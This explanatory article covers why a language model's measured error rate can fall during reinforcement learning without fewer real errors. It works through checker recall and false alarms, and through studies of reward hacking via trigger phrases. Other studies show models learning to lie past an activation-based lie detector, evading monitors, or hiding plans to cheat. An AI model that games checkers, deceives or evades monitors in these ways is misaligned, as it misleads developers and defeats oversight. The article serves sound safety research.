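# Fewer errors or better-hidden errors: interpreting a measured error rate that falls during training

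## What a measured error rate counts and the ways it can fall

Language models make factual mistakes and write programs that break on untested inputs. A common remedy is to train the model against a checker, which may be a program, another model or a person. The checker flags some of the model's outputs as wrong, and training adjusts the model so that flagged outputs become rarer. Developers track the share of outputs that are flagged, called the *measured error rate*, which falls when a training run goes well.

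Developers usually want to lower the *true error rate*, the share of outputs that are wrong, whether or not the checker flags them. The measured and true rates often fall together. But a model can also reach a low measured rate while making as many mistakes as before, if the checker accepts the kind of mistakes it makes or cannot judge the statements that contain them. A developer who sees only the flags cannot tell whether the true rate has fallen too.

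### How flags train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to earn higher rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes the version used to train most open reasoning models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples a group of responses to a prompt. For a mathematics problem, the checker extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key; for a programming task, it runs the code against a set of tests. A response earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm then scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative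 scores less likely.

If six of eight responses to a problem pass, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing response scores about +0.58 and each failing one about −1.73. The calculation doesn't take correctness into account, so if one of the six passing responses is wrong, it still scores +0.58, and the update makes it more likely along with the other five. If all eight pass, every score is zero and the group contributes nothing to training, no matter how many of the responses are wrong.

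Long factual answers need a finer unit than the whole answer, since one answer may contain dozens of statements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model with a checker that breaks each answer into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and uses a language model to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. Their reward is based mainly on the share of claims that are supported. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a scheme in which the checker compares the whole response with retrieved documents and gives it a single score of 1 or 0.

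A published error rate depends on the unit counted. If an answer makes forty claims and one is flagged, the error rate is 2.5% per claim and 100% per answer. From here on, error rates are per claim, and a short answer or a program counts as one claim. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, meaning the rule that maps prompts to outputs.

### Terms, and two opposite meanings of "false positive"

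A checker can pass a wrong claim, which is a *miss*, or flag a correct one, which is a *false alarm*. Among the claims it checks, its *recall* is the share of wrong claims that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it flags. There are also claims it cannot judge. For example, a checker that relies on web search cannot judge a claim about something no web page covers. The *checkable share* is the fraction of all claims that the checker can judge.

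The *undetected-error rate* is the share of all claims that are wrong and not flagged, which includes both missed errors and errors in uncheckable claims. *Detection evasion* is any change in the policy's outputs that makes the checker less likely to flag the policy's errors. The term doesn't imply intent. In the group of eight above, the update favoured whatever made six responses pass, which required no plan. A *held-out verifier* is a second judge that evaluates the outputs but whose verdicts are never used in the reward.

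The literature has no common vocabulary for these quantities, and papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. In medicine a positive test flags a disease, so a false positive is a healthy person flagged as ill. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests language models on medical physics calculations and on finding errors in them, follows the medical usage, where detection means judging a planted error incorrect and a false alarm means judging a correct calculation incorrect. Papers on training tend to count approval as the positive verdict. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of loopholes in checkers, defines a "silent false positive" as a wrong output that the checker accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) likewise uses the term for incorrect programs that earn reward, and so do Gupta and Joshi.

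| Event or rate | Name if a flag is "positive" | Name if approval is "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Miss: wrong claim, passed | false negative | false positive |
| False alarm: correct claim, flagged | false positive | false negative |
| Recall (share of errors flagged) | sensitivity, true positive rate | specificity, true negative rate |
| False-alarm rate | 1 − specificity | 1 − sensitivity |

Even "recall" can refer to catching wrong answers in one paper and accepting correct ones in another. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based mathematics checkers have an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, meaning the share of *correct* answers that the checkers accept. In the terms used here, that is a false-alarm rate of 7% to 14%, and it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the checkers catch. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines a judge's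 sensitivity as the probability that it marks a correct response correct. Numbers from different papers are safe to compare only after checking which verdict each paper treats as positive.

### The central identity

Let k be the checkable share, e_c the error rate among checkable claims, e_u the error rate among uncheckable claims, s the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Of all claims made, a fraction k·e_c is checkable and wrong, and the checker flags a share s of those. A further fraction k(1 − e_c) is checkable and correct, and the checker flags a share f of those. The measured error rate m, counted per claim made, is the sum:

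m = k[s·e_c + f(1 − e_c)]

The true error rate, call it t, is

t = k·e_c + (1 − k)·e_u

and the undetected-error rate, call it u, is

u = k(1 − s)·e_c + (1 − k)·e_u

The expression for m includes s and f, which describe the checker's behaviour and are not part of the true rate. It does not include e_u, so the policy could get every uncheckable claim wrong without changing m. This assumes that the checker does not flag claims it cannot judge. A checker that flags everything it fails to confirm adds 1 − k to the measured rate, so uncheckable claims then count against the policy.

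When every claim is checkable (k = 1), the identity is a result from medical screening. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and showed how to correct it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and Lee and colleagues apply the same relation to language models that grade other models' answers.

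Figures from Gupta and Joshi's survey show how much the measured rate depends on the checker. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker flagged 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, so s = 1 and f = 0.104. A language model doing the same job passed 33.6% of wrong answers and flagged 16.2% of correct ones, so s = 0.664 and f = 0.162. If a policy is wrong 20% of the time, the identity gives a measured rate of 28.3% with the rule-based checker and 26.2% with the language model. If training then lowers the true rate to 5% without changing s or f, the measured rates become 14.9% and 18.7%. The true rate has fallen by 15 points, but the measured rate has fallen by 13 points with the rule-based checker and by less than 8 with the language model.

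Rewriting the identity as m = k[f + (s − f)·e_c] shows why. False alarms set a minimum for the measured rate, and the difference s − f, known as Youden's J, determines how steeply the measured rate changes with the true one. When s = f, the checker flags right and wrong claims equally often, so m does not depend on e_c.

That calculation held s and f fixed, but both can change because they depend on the outputs being checked as well as on the checker. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models judge the answers that two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology questions from an exam-style benchmark. With one of the judges, s − f was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 12.7 points lower on one judge's raw verdicts and 11.5 points lower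 on the other's.

Comparing error rates before and after training also compares two models, the earlier policy and the later one. These probably resemble each other more than Gemma resembles Qwen. But Fiedler's study involved no training, so neither model was pushed toward answers that the judges would pass.

### How the number comes down

Ideally, a measured error rate falls because e_c falls. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a system that compresses long records of user behaviour so that a language model can answer questions about them. Training used a reward that penalised four kinds of error, including fabrication, and a stronger, independent judge then assessed 1,000 answers. Fabrication dropped from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 56% to 90%. Completeness stayed at about 91.5%, so refusals do not explain the gain, although missed or incomplete answers became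 slightly more common. Human evaluation showed the same trend. This is good evidence of fewer errors because it comes from judges other than the one used for the reward.

The measured rate also falls when recall falls. This can happen without any change to the checker if the policy's errors shift towards a kind that the checker passes, and rewarding whatever passes can cause that shift. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a small case in which the shift was almost complete. A language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, and the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. After twenty rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, though only 2.2% were correct.

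In the notation above, the measured error rate is 0.6%, the true error rate is 97.8%, and recall is about 0.6%. Moya and colleagues planted the loophole on purpose, and their starting model had already seen demonstrations of responses that exploited it. The case therefore shows how far the two rates can differ, but not how often they do. The experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a checker with a less blatant gap, which accepted wrong numbers within an interval next to the right one. Training again drove the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted close to 100%. The paper advises against judging a checker by its average error rate at the start of training. The identity shows why, since the s that matters is the one for the policy's current outputs.

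A measured error rate can also fall because false alarms disappear. A string-matching checker may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, mostly rejected for their language, formatting or notation. A policy trained against a checker like that can eliminate up to 38.5% of its rejections by learning the preferred format, without getting better at mathematics. Their survey describes similar behavior, such as policies answering in Chinese when the checker rejects English. This doesn't make the answers less accurate, but a developer who reads the whole drop as fewer mistakes will overstate the progress.

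The effect grows as real errors become rare. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong, recall is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Correct flags then fall on 1.6% of claims and false alarms on another 4.9%, so three in four flags are mistaken. *MedPhysBench* gives the general formula for the share of flags that point at a real error. Halving the false-alarm rate lowers m from 6.5% to about 4.1%, a fall of more than a third, even though no errors have been corrected.

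The factor k multiplies everything in m, so the measured error rate per claim falls in proportion when the policy makes fewer claims that the checker can judge, for instance by becoming vague. The checker's accuracy doesn't have to change for this to happen, so a developer who tests the checker on the claims it still handles will find it as accurate as before.

Padding lowers an answer's error rate by adding correct claims to the denominator. An answer with 20 claims, 4 of them wrong, has an error rate of 20%. Add 20 easy, true claims and the rate falls to 10%, though the same 4 errors remain. Chen and colleagues saw an extreme version in their early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes is, their model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were hard to find, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical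 model, addresses the same weakness by weighting claims so that an error in a core diagnostic statement counts more than one in marginal content.

The policy can also leave out claims it might get wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that an answer with a single correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, and is far easier to produce. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports models that avoid hallucinations by lowering the information density of their answers.

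Padding and trimming are awkward cases because the true error rate really does fall. Nobody has hidden anything from the checker. The answers have become less useful, or no less wrong in the places that matter, and an error *rate* does not register either change. Counts do: errors per answer and correct claims per answer. Chen and colleagues added a term for the number of supported facts and another for answer quality compared with a reference model. With those in place, the supported share of claims rose by 23.1 percentage points on average over six benchmarks while the answers contained 23% more supported facts, which neither trimming nor a wave of new errors could produce. (Padding could in principle, and the quality term is there to discourage it.)

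### One fall, several explanations

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 claims, all checkable, and 200 are wrong. The checker has a recall of 80% and raises no false alarms, so it flags 160 claims and m is 16%. After training, the policy again makes 1,000 claims and the checker flags 80, so m has halved to 8%. The table shows the starting point and three situations that would each produce the new rate.

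| | Wrong claims | Recall | Flagged | Wrong and unflagged | Wrong share of passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 80% | 160 | 40 | 4.8% |
| After: half the errors | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| After: half the recall | 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 | 13.0% |
| After: more errors, much lower recall | 320 | 25% | 80 | 240 | 26.1% |

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) gives the formula for the last column, which is the overall error rate times the missed share of errors, divided by the share of claims that go through unreviewed. The result is the risk that a claim the checker let stand is wrong. Training cuts this risk by more than half in the good case and multiplies it by more than five in the worst, although the developer's chart of flagged claims is the same in both.

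If the checker raises no false alarms, any other pair with s·e_c = 8% would also fit the measurement, from 80 wrong claims that the checker always catches to 1,000 wrong claims of which it catches 8%. The measurement therefore gives only a lower bound of 80 wrong claims. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) relies on this kind of bound. Its automated judge, which looked for answers that follow a state's line, rarely flagged an answer wrongly but missed many, so the paper says to read its measured 10.91% as "at least 10.91%". If a checker does raise false alarms, even the lower bound no longer holds, because all 80 flags could be mistaken.

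A halved measured error rate means a halved true rate only if the checker misses the same fraction of errors before and after training. In that case the trend is right even if the level is off. The same study uses a similar argument to compare groups, and it works there on the condition that the groups share one recall, which then cancels. Recall may not stay the same during training, so the argument may fail for a before-and-after comparison.

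Suppose the policy still makes 1,000 claims, but the checker can now judge only 500 of them. Among those 500, the error rate is still 20% and recall is still 80%, so 100 are wrong and the checker flags 80. The measured rate has fallen from 16% to 8% per claim made, but is unchanged at 16% per checkable claim. Two teams with the same data could therefore report a halving or no change, depending on the denominator. The true error rate is now 10% plus half of e_u, which could be anything from 10% to 60%.

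Dividing by checkable claims is the better practice, but it helps this much only because right and wrong claims became uncheckable in equal proportion. If the policy instead made 100 of its 200 wrong claims uncheckable and left the rest unchanged, 900 checkable claims would remain. Of these, 100 would be wrong and the checker would flag 80 of those, giving a rate of 8.9% per checkable claim. Both versions of the measured rate would fall by nearly half, although the policy would still make 200 wrong claims in 1,000.

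### What would tell the explanations apart

Better logging of the same verdicts does not help distinguish fewer errors from better-hidden ones. Moya and colleagues prove this for a checker that never changes and never rejects a correct response. Even a complete record of a training run, with every prompt, response and verdict and the model's parameters and gradients at each step, would be the same whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were wrong. The checker would have given the same verdicts either way, so the rewards and the resulting updates would also have been the same. An alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in both cases.

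The proof applies to records that contain no information about correctness beyond the verdicts. A person reading the responses also has their own knowledge of what is correct, and would have noticed the problem in the digit-replacement case within a few examples.

A measured error rate of zero is no safer to trust than a low one. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated agent that takes food and drink orders. Its quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate could not catch quality defects because it reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded conditions, and nobody had connected it to the judge that scored quality. That judge's notes often described the defects the reviewers confirmed.

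The worry is an instance of Goodhart's law (after the economist Charles Goodhart), the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a training run the measure is m, and the optimisation acts on every term in the identity at once, including those that have nothing to do with truth.

To separate the explanations, a developer has to measure those terms. With the checker's recall and false-alarm rate on the policy's *current* outputs, the developer can solve the identity for e_c and distinguish fewer errors from more misses or fewer false alarms. Logging the checkable share, k, throughout the run shows whether it is shrinking. Measuring the error rate among uncheckable claims requires another judge, since the checker cannot assess them. Counting the claims and errors in each answer shows whether the policy is padding or trimming its answers. All of these measurements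 except k and the number of claims require a source of truth outside the training loop: a held-out verifier, people who examine a sample of what the checker passed, or planted errors whose number is known.

Gupta and Joshi recommend that training papers report both of the checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training, with a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward. Almost every checker error rate in their survey came from a fixed set of outputs instead.

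## When training removes errors and when it hides them

A checker's recall can fall during training even if nobody touches the checker. The usual explanation is selection: because a wrong output that passes gets the same push as a correct one, errors that the checker misses can spread while those that it catches die out. The argument has four premises:

1. The checker misses some errors.
2. Its misses depend on features of the output that the policy can control, such as wording, length or format.
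3. The policy produces outputs with those features often enough for the reward to reinforce them.
4. A missed error pays at least as well as a correct answer, and is either easier to produce or better rewarded.

If all four hold, the conclusion is hard to reject. But each can fail, and if one does, a developer who trains against an imperfect checker may get roughly what they wanted.

Hardly anyone disputes that checkers miss errors, though some miss very few. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accept are correct. But that figure describes ordinary outputs, and a checker can still accept many wrong answers that rarely appear in them. One checker in their survey accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. Software tests leave more room for wrong answers to pass. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from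 SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that passed despite being known to be wrong. Even a program that checks formal proofs confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the other three premises.

### Random and systematic errors

If a checker passes every wrong output with the same probability, the policy can't improve its chance of passing by switching from one kind of wrong output to another. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues call such errors *random*, meaning that their probability may differ between correct and wrong responses but doesn't otherwise depend on the prompt or the response. The probability of a *systematic* error does, as when a checker passes any answer that contains a certain word.

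Random errors weaken the training signal without redirecting it. Let r be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The checker passes a correct output with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability 1 − s, where f is the false-alarm rate and s the recall. The expected reward is therefore

(1 − s) + (s − f)·r

The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from this. The constant 1 − s appears in both and cancels, which leaves

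(s − f)·(r − average r)

A perfect checker would give r − average r. Random errors multiply that signal by s − f, the quantity called Youden's J above. Since the miss rate is 1 − s,

J = 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate

The algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which the checker's errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* shows that the average scores of correct and wrong outputs then differ by J/σ. The language-model checker from the MATH-500 example has a recall of 66.4% and a false-alarm rate of 16.2%. If the policy is wrong 20% of the time, J is 0.50, σ is 0.44, and the two averages differ by 1.14, compared with 2.5 for a perfect checker. Training still pushes towards correct answers, but less than half as hard.

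From this the paper derives an equation for p, the share of wrong outputs on a prompt, where η is the learning rate:

dp/dt = −η·(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, p shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, p shows no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. The size of J affects the speed of learning, but p approaches the same endpoint for any positive J. In experiments on Python programming with a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, the direction of learning reversed at J = 0, as predicted.

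Real training runs stop, so slower learning usually means a worse model at the end. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy in those experiments reached 20.8% with clean rewards and between 14.6% and 16.0% with noisy rewards at J = 0.3. The lower figure came from noise made up mostly of misses. The equation allows for that difference because σ depends on the mix of errors as well as on J. When most outputs are wrong, noise made up mostly of misses gives a larger σ, which slows learning.

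Random errors leave s and f constant, so if the checkable share is also constant, a fall in the measured error rate reflects fewer errors among the claims that the checker judges. The fall may understate the progress, but it can't come from better hiding.

Systematic misses don't always give the policy something to exploit. A test suite may be too weak on particular problems, but the policy doesn't choose which problems it gets. Gupta and Joshi describe a run on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, in which tests that passed some wrong code inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on held-out problems. The amount of wrong code that passed did not grow over 800 steps, so the gap between the reward and the true success rate did not widen.

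### Whether the policy finds the gap

Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a checker's errors depend on the response it is checking. They took a perfect checker for sums of several decimal numbers, added one type of error at a time, and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
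|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Flags a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Flags correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

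Systematic false alarms did little lasting damage, because the policy could learn to avoid them and still had to get the sum right. Systematic misses did much more damage. The result also depended heavily on which keyword was the trigger, although both keywords created the same loophole.

The difference arose because the two words appeared in different kinds of response. A response that began with "Certainly" usually worked through the sum properly. With "python" as the trigger, the models learned to write something like a program and then make up its output, so rewarding the word also rewarded made-up answers. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They score each response relative to its group, as in training but with a perfect checker, then average the scores of the responses that contain the trigger. A negative value means that responses with the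 trigger are worse than average.

They then repeated the experiment with about sixty three-word phrases. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to make training collapse if they were common at the start, and tended to disappear before they could do harm if they were rare. "Reason step by" and "let me verify", for example, had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8% of initial responses and the second in 5.9%. Training ended with 2% of answers correct when the first phrase was the trigger and 89% when the second was.

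One objection to the third premise is that a loophole the policy rarely enters may never matter. The best evidence for this is that an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the trigger "python" in training, and the loophole had no visible effect on it. Rarity is weaker protection when the trigger tends to appear in correct answers. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even from a low starting frequency, because training reinforced the correct answers that contained them, and accuracy then levelled off below what a perfect checker would have produced.

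How reliably the exploit works also matters. When "python" got a made-up answer passed only half the time, while correct answers always passed, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally.

A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers can still produce worse models. The checker described earlier, which passed near misses on only one side of the correct answer, accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that passed them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that accepting errors on only one side pushed the models to consistently over- or underestimate.

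Researchers had planted these errors in a simple task, but the general pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, and checkers with gaps that nobody planted have failed in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe training against a language-model judge that wrongly rewarded generic opening phrases. After training, 94% of outputs consisted of one such phrase. Against another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The other five did not, so whether a policy finds a gap depends partly on luck. The outcome of rubric-graded training also depends on whether the policy finds the grader's weakness.

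### What a missed error pays

Under a pass-or-fail reward, an error the checker misses and a correct answer both earn 1. One reason the policy might still drift towards such errors is that they can be easier to produce than correct answers. A policy that solves 30% of problems but can get a made-up answer accepted every time will earn more by making answers up. Once every response in a group passes, the policy has nothing left to learn from them, and its accuracy stays where it is.

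*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when such rewards teach a model to make claims that it can't support, and gives a way to check a reward for this before training. Its experiments use small models on a synthetic task, a programming task and school mathematics, and don't cover open-ended tasks.

Training is more likely to hide errors when an error the judge misses gets a higher reward than a correct answer. This can easily happen when people or preference models judge answers, since they may score a pleasing falsehood above an awkward truth. Cundy and Gleave (2025) built that incentive into an experiment in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether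 anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. The truthful answer admits that the app recommended unsuitable content to minors, and the deceptive one denies that anything happened.

The checker was a lie detector, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the data and could make it catch more lies by accepting more false alarms. They simulated cheap reviewers who prefer the deceptive answers, and careful reviewers who take over when the detector flags an answer. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. They used these rewards to generate preferences between the paired answers, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them with one of two algorithms.

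The first, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is the group-based method described earlier. It is *on-policy*, meaning the policy learns from answers it has just generated. Cundy and Gleave fitted a reward model to the preferences, had the policy generate eight answers to each prompt, and scored them with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is *off-policy* in their setup. It trains the policy on the fixed pairs in the dataset, so the policy gets no feedback on whether a new lie would pass.

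Under GRPO, the outcome depended sharply on the detector's recall, the share of lies in the dataset that it caught. The starting model lied in 22% of its answers. After training, it lied in 8% with a detector that caught 95% of lies, but in 93% with one that caught 57%. In the main results, the shift to widespread lying came at a recall of roughly 70% to 75%, below which deception exceeded 85%. DPO produced no such jump, and its deception rate stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, for example, it was 15%.

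Simple arithmetic shows why the location of the switch is surprising. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie earns −1 with probability p and 2 otherwise:

expected reward for a lie = −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p

A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, while a lie told at random earns 2 − 3p on average, where p is the detector's recall. Lying at random therefore earns a higher reward than telling the truth only if recall is below one third. At 70% recall, such a lie would earn −0.1 on average. Yet policies trained with detectors at about that recall lied in most of their answers.

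Cundy and Gleave found that the trained policies evaded the detector used in their training with very high probability, although the detector's recall on the lies in the dataset had been 70%. The policies' lies were probably harder to detect than those in the dataset, because GRPO selected for lies that the detector missed. The detector's recall on the policies' own lies had evidently fallen well below 70%.

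The one-third threshold is approximate because GRPO used the reward model's scores, not the exact rewards, but this doesn't explain the gap. The simulated preferences would make even a reward model that couldn't distinguish undetected lies from detected ones rank lies above truths only when recall was below about 40%. The location of the switch did depend on the reward model. In an additional comparison, Cundy and Gleave put it near 60% for their usual reward model and near 75% for one trained directly on the true rewards. The more accurate reward model thus led to deception over a wider range of detectors, presumably because it was better at distinguishing which lies would go undetected.

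They also varied the *KL penalty*, a standard part of such training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for its outputs have moved from those of a reference model. The algorithm maximises

reward − β·(KL divergence from the reference model)

so a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. The reference model here rarely lied. With recall around 70%, raising β brought deception down towards zero, while values below 0.05 led to about 90% undetected lies, increasingly written to a formula. With recall around 90%, β mattered much less. A penalty of this kind helps by keeping the policy away from outputs that it would otherwise discover, and it would offer little protection if the reference model already produced the errors in question.

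*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* tests a narrower penalty, which applies to changes in the model's predictions on the prompt but not to changes in its responses. In *reward hacking*, a model earns reward through a loophole. On three tasks where ordinary training led to reward hacking in up to 100% of cases, the penalty kept the rate under 3%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

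Cundy and Gleave's detector still scored many of the evasive policies' lies well above truthful answers, though just below the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold would have caught these lies but also raised more false alarms. Training seems to have lowered the lies' scores about as far as the reward required.

The experiment used one dataset, models of up to 8 billion parameters and reviewers who followed a fixed formula, so the 70% figure is unlikely to carry over to other settings. The experiment also showed that recall measured in advance can badly overstate recall on what the policy later writes, and this finding seems more general. In related work from 2025, OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model's stated plans to cheat could lead it to cheat without stating them.

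### Penalties from imperfect monitors

Developers can also add a second checker, usually called a monitor, to penalise outputs that exploit the first. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* introduces three environments for studying this with a small model, Qwen3-4B. In one, the model can pass a programming task by overwriting the tests.

A benchmark with the same model and the same kind of loophole compared four sources for the penalty. Without any penalty, the model found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps and went on to exploit it in about 79% of its answers to new problems. Penalties from a monitor with access to the truth reduced this rate to around zero. When the researchers made that monitor wrong 10% of the time, the rate averaged 15%, because the model started exploiting the loophole in one of the runs.

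The third monitor was a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations much as Cundy and Gleave's detector does. It was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet the policy didn't learn to hack in any run. The fourth, a language model acting as a judge, was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, and its penalties still gave some protection. However, the policy learned less programming because of the judge's many false alarms.

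Overall accuracy was thus a poor guide to which penalty would work. Why a 90% accurate monitor should do worse than an 80% accurate probe is unclear, and with so few runs it may partly be chance. The size of the penalty offers one explanation for the failure. An honest but wrong program earned 0.5 points for its format. A caught hack also earned 0.5, and an uncaught one earned 3.5. With one hack in ten slipping through, the average was

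0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A correct program earned a much higher reward than that, but on problems that the policy couldn't solve, the alternative to hacking earned 0.5. The fourth premise of the selection argument is therefore stronger than necessary, because a missed error can spread if it earns more reward than anything else the policy can do. The monitor's mistakes were random in this case, but they still left hacks with a better chance of passing than honest failures, which the tests always rejected. The researchers calculated that a larger penalty would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1, at the risk of discouraging more of the correct programs that the monitor flagged by mistake.

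Evasion may also have contributed. In runs where hacking broke out, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training, while it changed little in the others. In one run with the judge, responses became much longer as the judge's accuracy fell, and it was known to do badly on long responses. These results fit the selection argument, but a handful of runs can't establish it.

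### Real improvement with imperfect checkers

Many training runs against faulty checkers have produced better models. The clearest cases involve random errors, as expected from the formula for J. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions. If the reversals are treated as random errors, J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When half the rewards were wrong, so that J was zero, the model did not learn.

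Plesner and colleagues, also in the survey, found that flipping up to 15% of rewards, a whole group of responses at a time, kept the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run's. Flipping 10% of rewards for individual responses lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The effect of flipped rewards also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value.

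A policy can improve while it exploits the checker, although the measured error rate then overstates the improvement. In the table above, Qwen went from 20.6% to 69.2% correct against a checker that passed near misses, while training drove that checker's recall close to zero. Some of the gain came from more consistent answers rather than new ability, since sampling the untrained model less randomly already raised its score to 53.3%. That leaves a gain of about 16 points.

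Egashira and colleagues also alternated the faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, and the faulty checker still passed nearly every wrong answer. But the policy had learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so there were fewer wrong answers to pass. The faulty checker's recall can therefore fall to near zero in a run that is removing errors, and a developer who sees this still needs to estimate how many errors remain.

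More accurate checkers generally help, though sometimes only a little. In one comparison cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the policy, while training with judges that were 81% accurate or less left it worse than before. These cut-offs come from one set of judges and tasks. In another result from the survey, a verifier far more accurate than a standard mathematics checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

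Useful rewards can come from labels that are mostly wrong. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers a question many times and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. At the start of one experiment, 37% of those majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and that of ten responses, one gives 12, three give 17 and six give six other wrong numbers. Using the majority answer, 17, as the label wrongly rewards the three 17s and wrongly rejects the 12, but rightly rejects the other six responses. With TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems.

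That gain should be interpreted cautiously, because there is evidence that the Qwen2.5-Math models had already seen common benchmark problems. Random rewards alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, so an improvement during training doesn't prove that the checker caused it. Gains from random rewards largely did not appear in other model families.

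The majority-vote method also depends on wrong answers being scattered. As training makes a model's answers more alike, more of the responses can agree on a wrong majority answer, and the share of correct rewards drops. In one longer run that Gupta and Joshi describe, that share fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

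## Telling harder remaining errors from newly hidden ones

A checker's recall can fall harmlessly during training if the policy stops making the mistakes that are easy to catch. Those that remain are mostly hard to catch, so the checker flags a smaller share of them. Recall also falls when the selection effect described above favours mistakes that the checker passes. A developer who finds that recall fell during training still doesn't know which of these happened.

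During training, an error can be *removed*, so that the policy now gets the point right, it can *remain* as it was, or it can become *newly hidden*. A newly hidden error is one where the policy still gets the point wrong but the checker no longer flags it.

### A worked example

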